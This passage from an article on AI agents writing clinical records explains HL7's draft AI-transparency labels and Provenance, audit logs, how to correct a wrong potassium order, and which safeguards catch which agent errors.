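If an agent turns out to have a fault, staff first need to know what it wrote. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires every entry that AI has influenced to have the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") in its metadata. The code does not show how much of the entry came from AI or whether a clinician reviewed it. Software can also label single fields, for example to show that AI supplied the interpretation in a report but not the measurements.

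A separate, linked entry called a Provenance can identify the model and its version, the prompt, the source data and the person who reviewed the result. Staff can then search for everything a faulty model wrote. They can also search by source, for instance to find every entry an agent based on a misleading transfer letter. HL7 stresses that such a search finds entries to review but does not show that they are wrong.

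However, Provenance is optional in the guide. If a hospital records only the label, it can find the entries that involved AI but can't tell which model wrote them. A hospital that lets agents place orders should therefore require both the label and Provenance.

Provenance lists the information the agent used. An audit log can also show what the agent searched for and what the system blocked it from seeing. After a wrong potassium order, the log could show whether the agent had opened the newer result.

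These labels are not yet an established standard. HL7 has put the guide to a ballot, but the ballot version carries a notice that no official version exists yet. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) lists an August demonstration that included a live rollout in German outpatient care.

### Reversing a bad write

Correcting the record does not necessarily undo what happened because of it. For the potassium order in the wrong chart, the options depend on how far the order has gone:

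| When staff notice the error | What they can do | What they cannot undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order is still a draft | Remove it | Usually nothing |
| The order is active | Cancel it in the EHR and at the pharmacy | Any delay in treating the right patient |
| The nurse has given the dose | Tell the clinician, check the patient's potassium and treat the patient if necessary | The patient's exposure to the drug |
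| Other entries have copied the order | Correct each copy | Decisions that people have already made based on it |

After a nurse has given the dose, staff can mark the order as "entered-in-error", but they have to keep the administration record. Without it, the next doctor might not understand why the patient's potassium was high. Patient/4471 also still needs the original treatment, so cancelling the wrong order doesn't complete the correction.

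Other effects are equally permanent, such as a patient reading a wrong diagnosis or a laboratory drawing blood on a mistaken order. Writes with serious effects that are hard to reverse should therefore remain drafts until a person approves them. A wrongly recorded height is easier to correct, as long as nobody has used it to calculate a dose.

### Matching errors to safeguards

| Error | Most useful safeguards | What can still get through |
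| --- | --- | --- |
| The server changes or drops a field | Follow-up read | Fields that the postcondition leaves out |
| The reply is lost | Check before retrying, with an idempotency key | Slow requests on servers without keys |
| Wrong patient | Independent identity check and the user's confirmation | Duplicate charts and careless confirmations |
| Wrong dose or unit | Second calculation, drug-specific rules and review by a model | Calculations that share a wrong weight or result |
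| Wrong drug or test code | Postcondition from the clinician's instruction, and review by a model | Mistakes in the instruction |
| Outdated or misleading information | Search for newer results and conflicting sources, and a clinician's review | False information that nothing in the record contradicts |
| Unnecessary order | Rule that ties the order to a laboratory result, and a clinician's review | Decisions that no rule covers |
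| Missing order | Postcondition set at the start of the task, and regular searches for untreated results | Needs that nobody has recorded |
| Order stalls after storage | Scheduled reads of pharmacy, nursing and laboratory entries | Steps that leave no entry |
| Same error in many charts | Monitoring, AI labels and Provenance | Entries without Provenance, and copies made by hand |
| Error discovered after treatment | Audit log, correction of every copy and care for the patient | Harm that has already happened |
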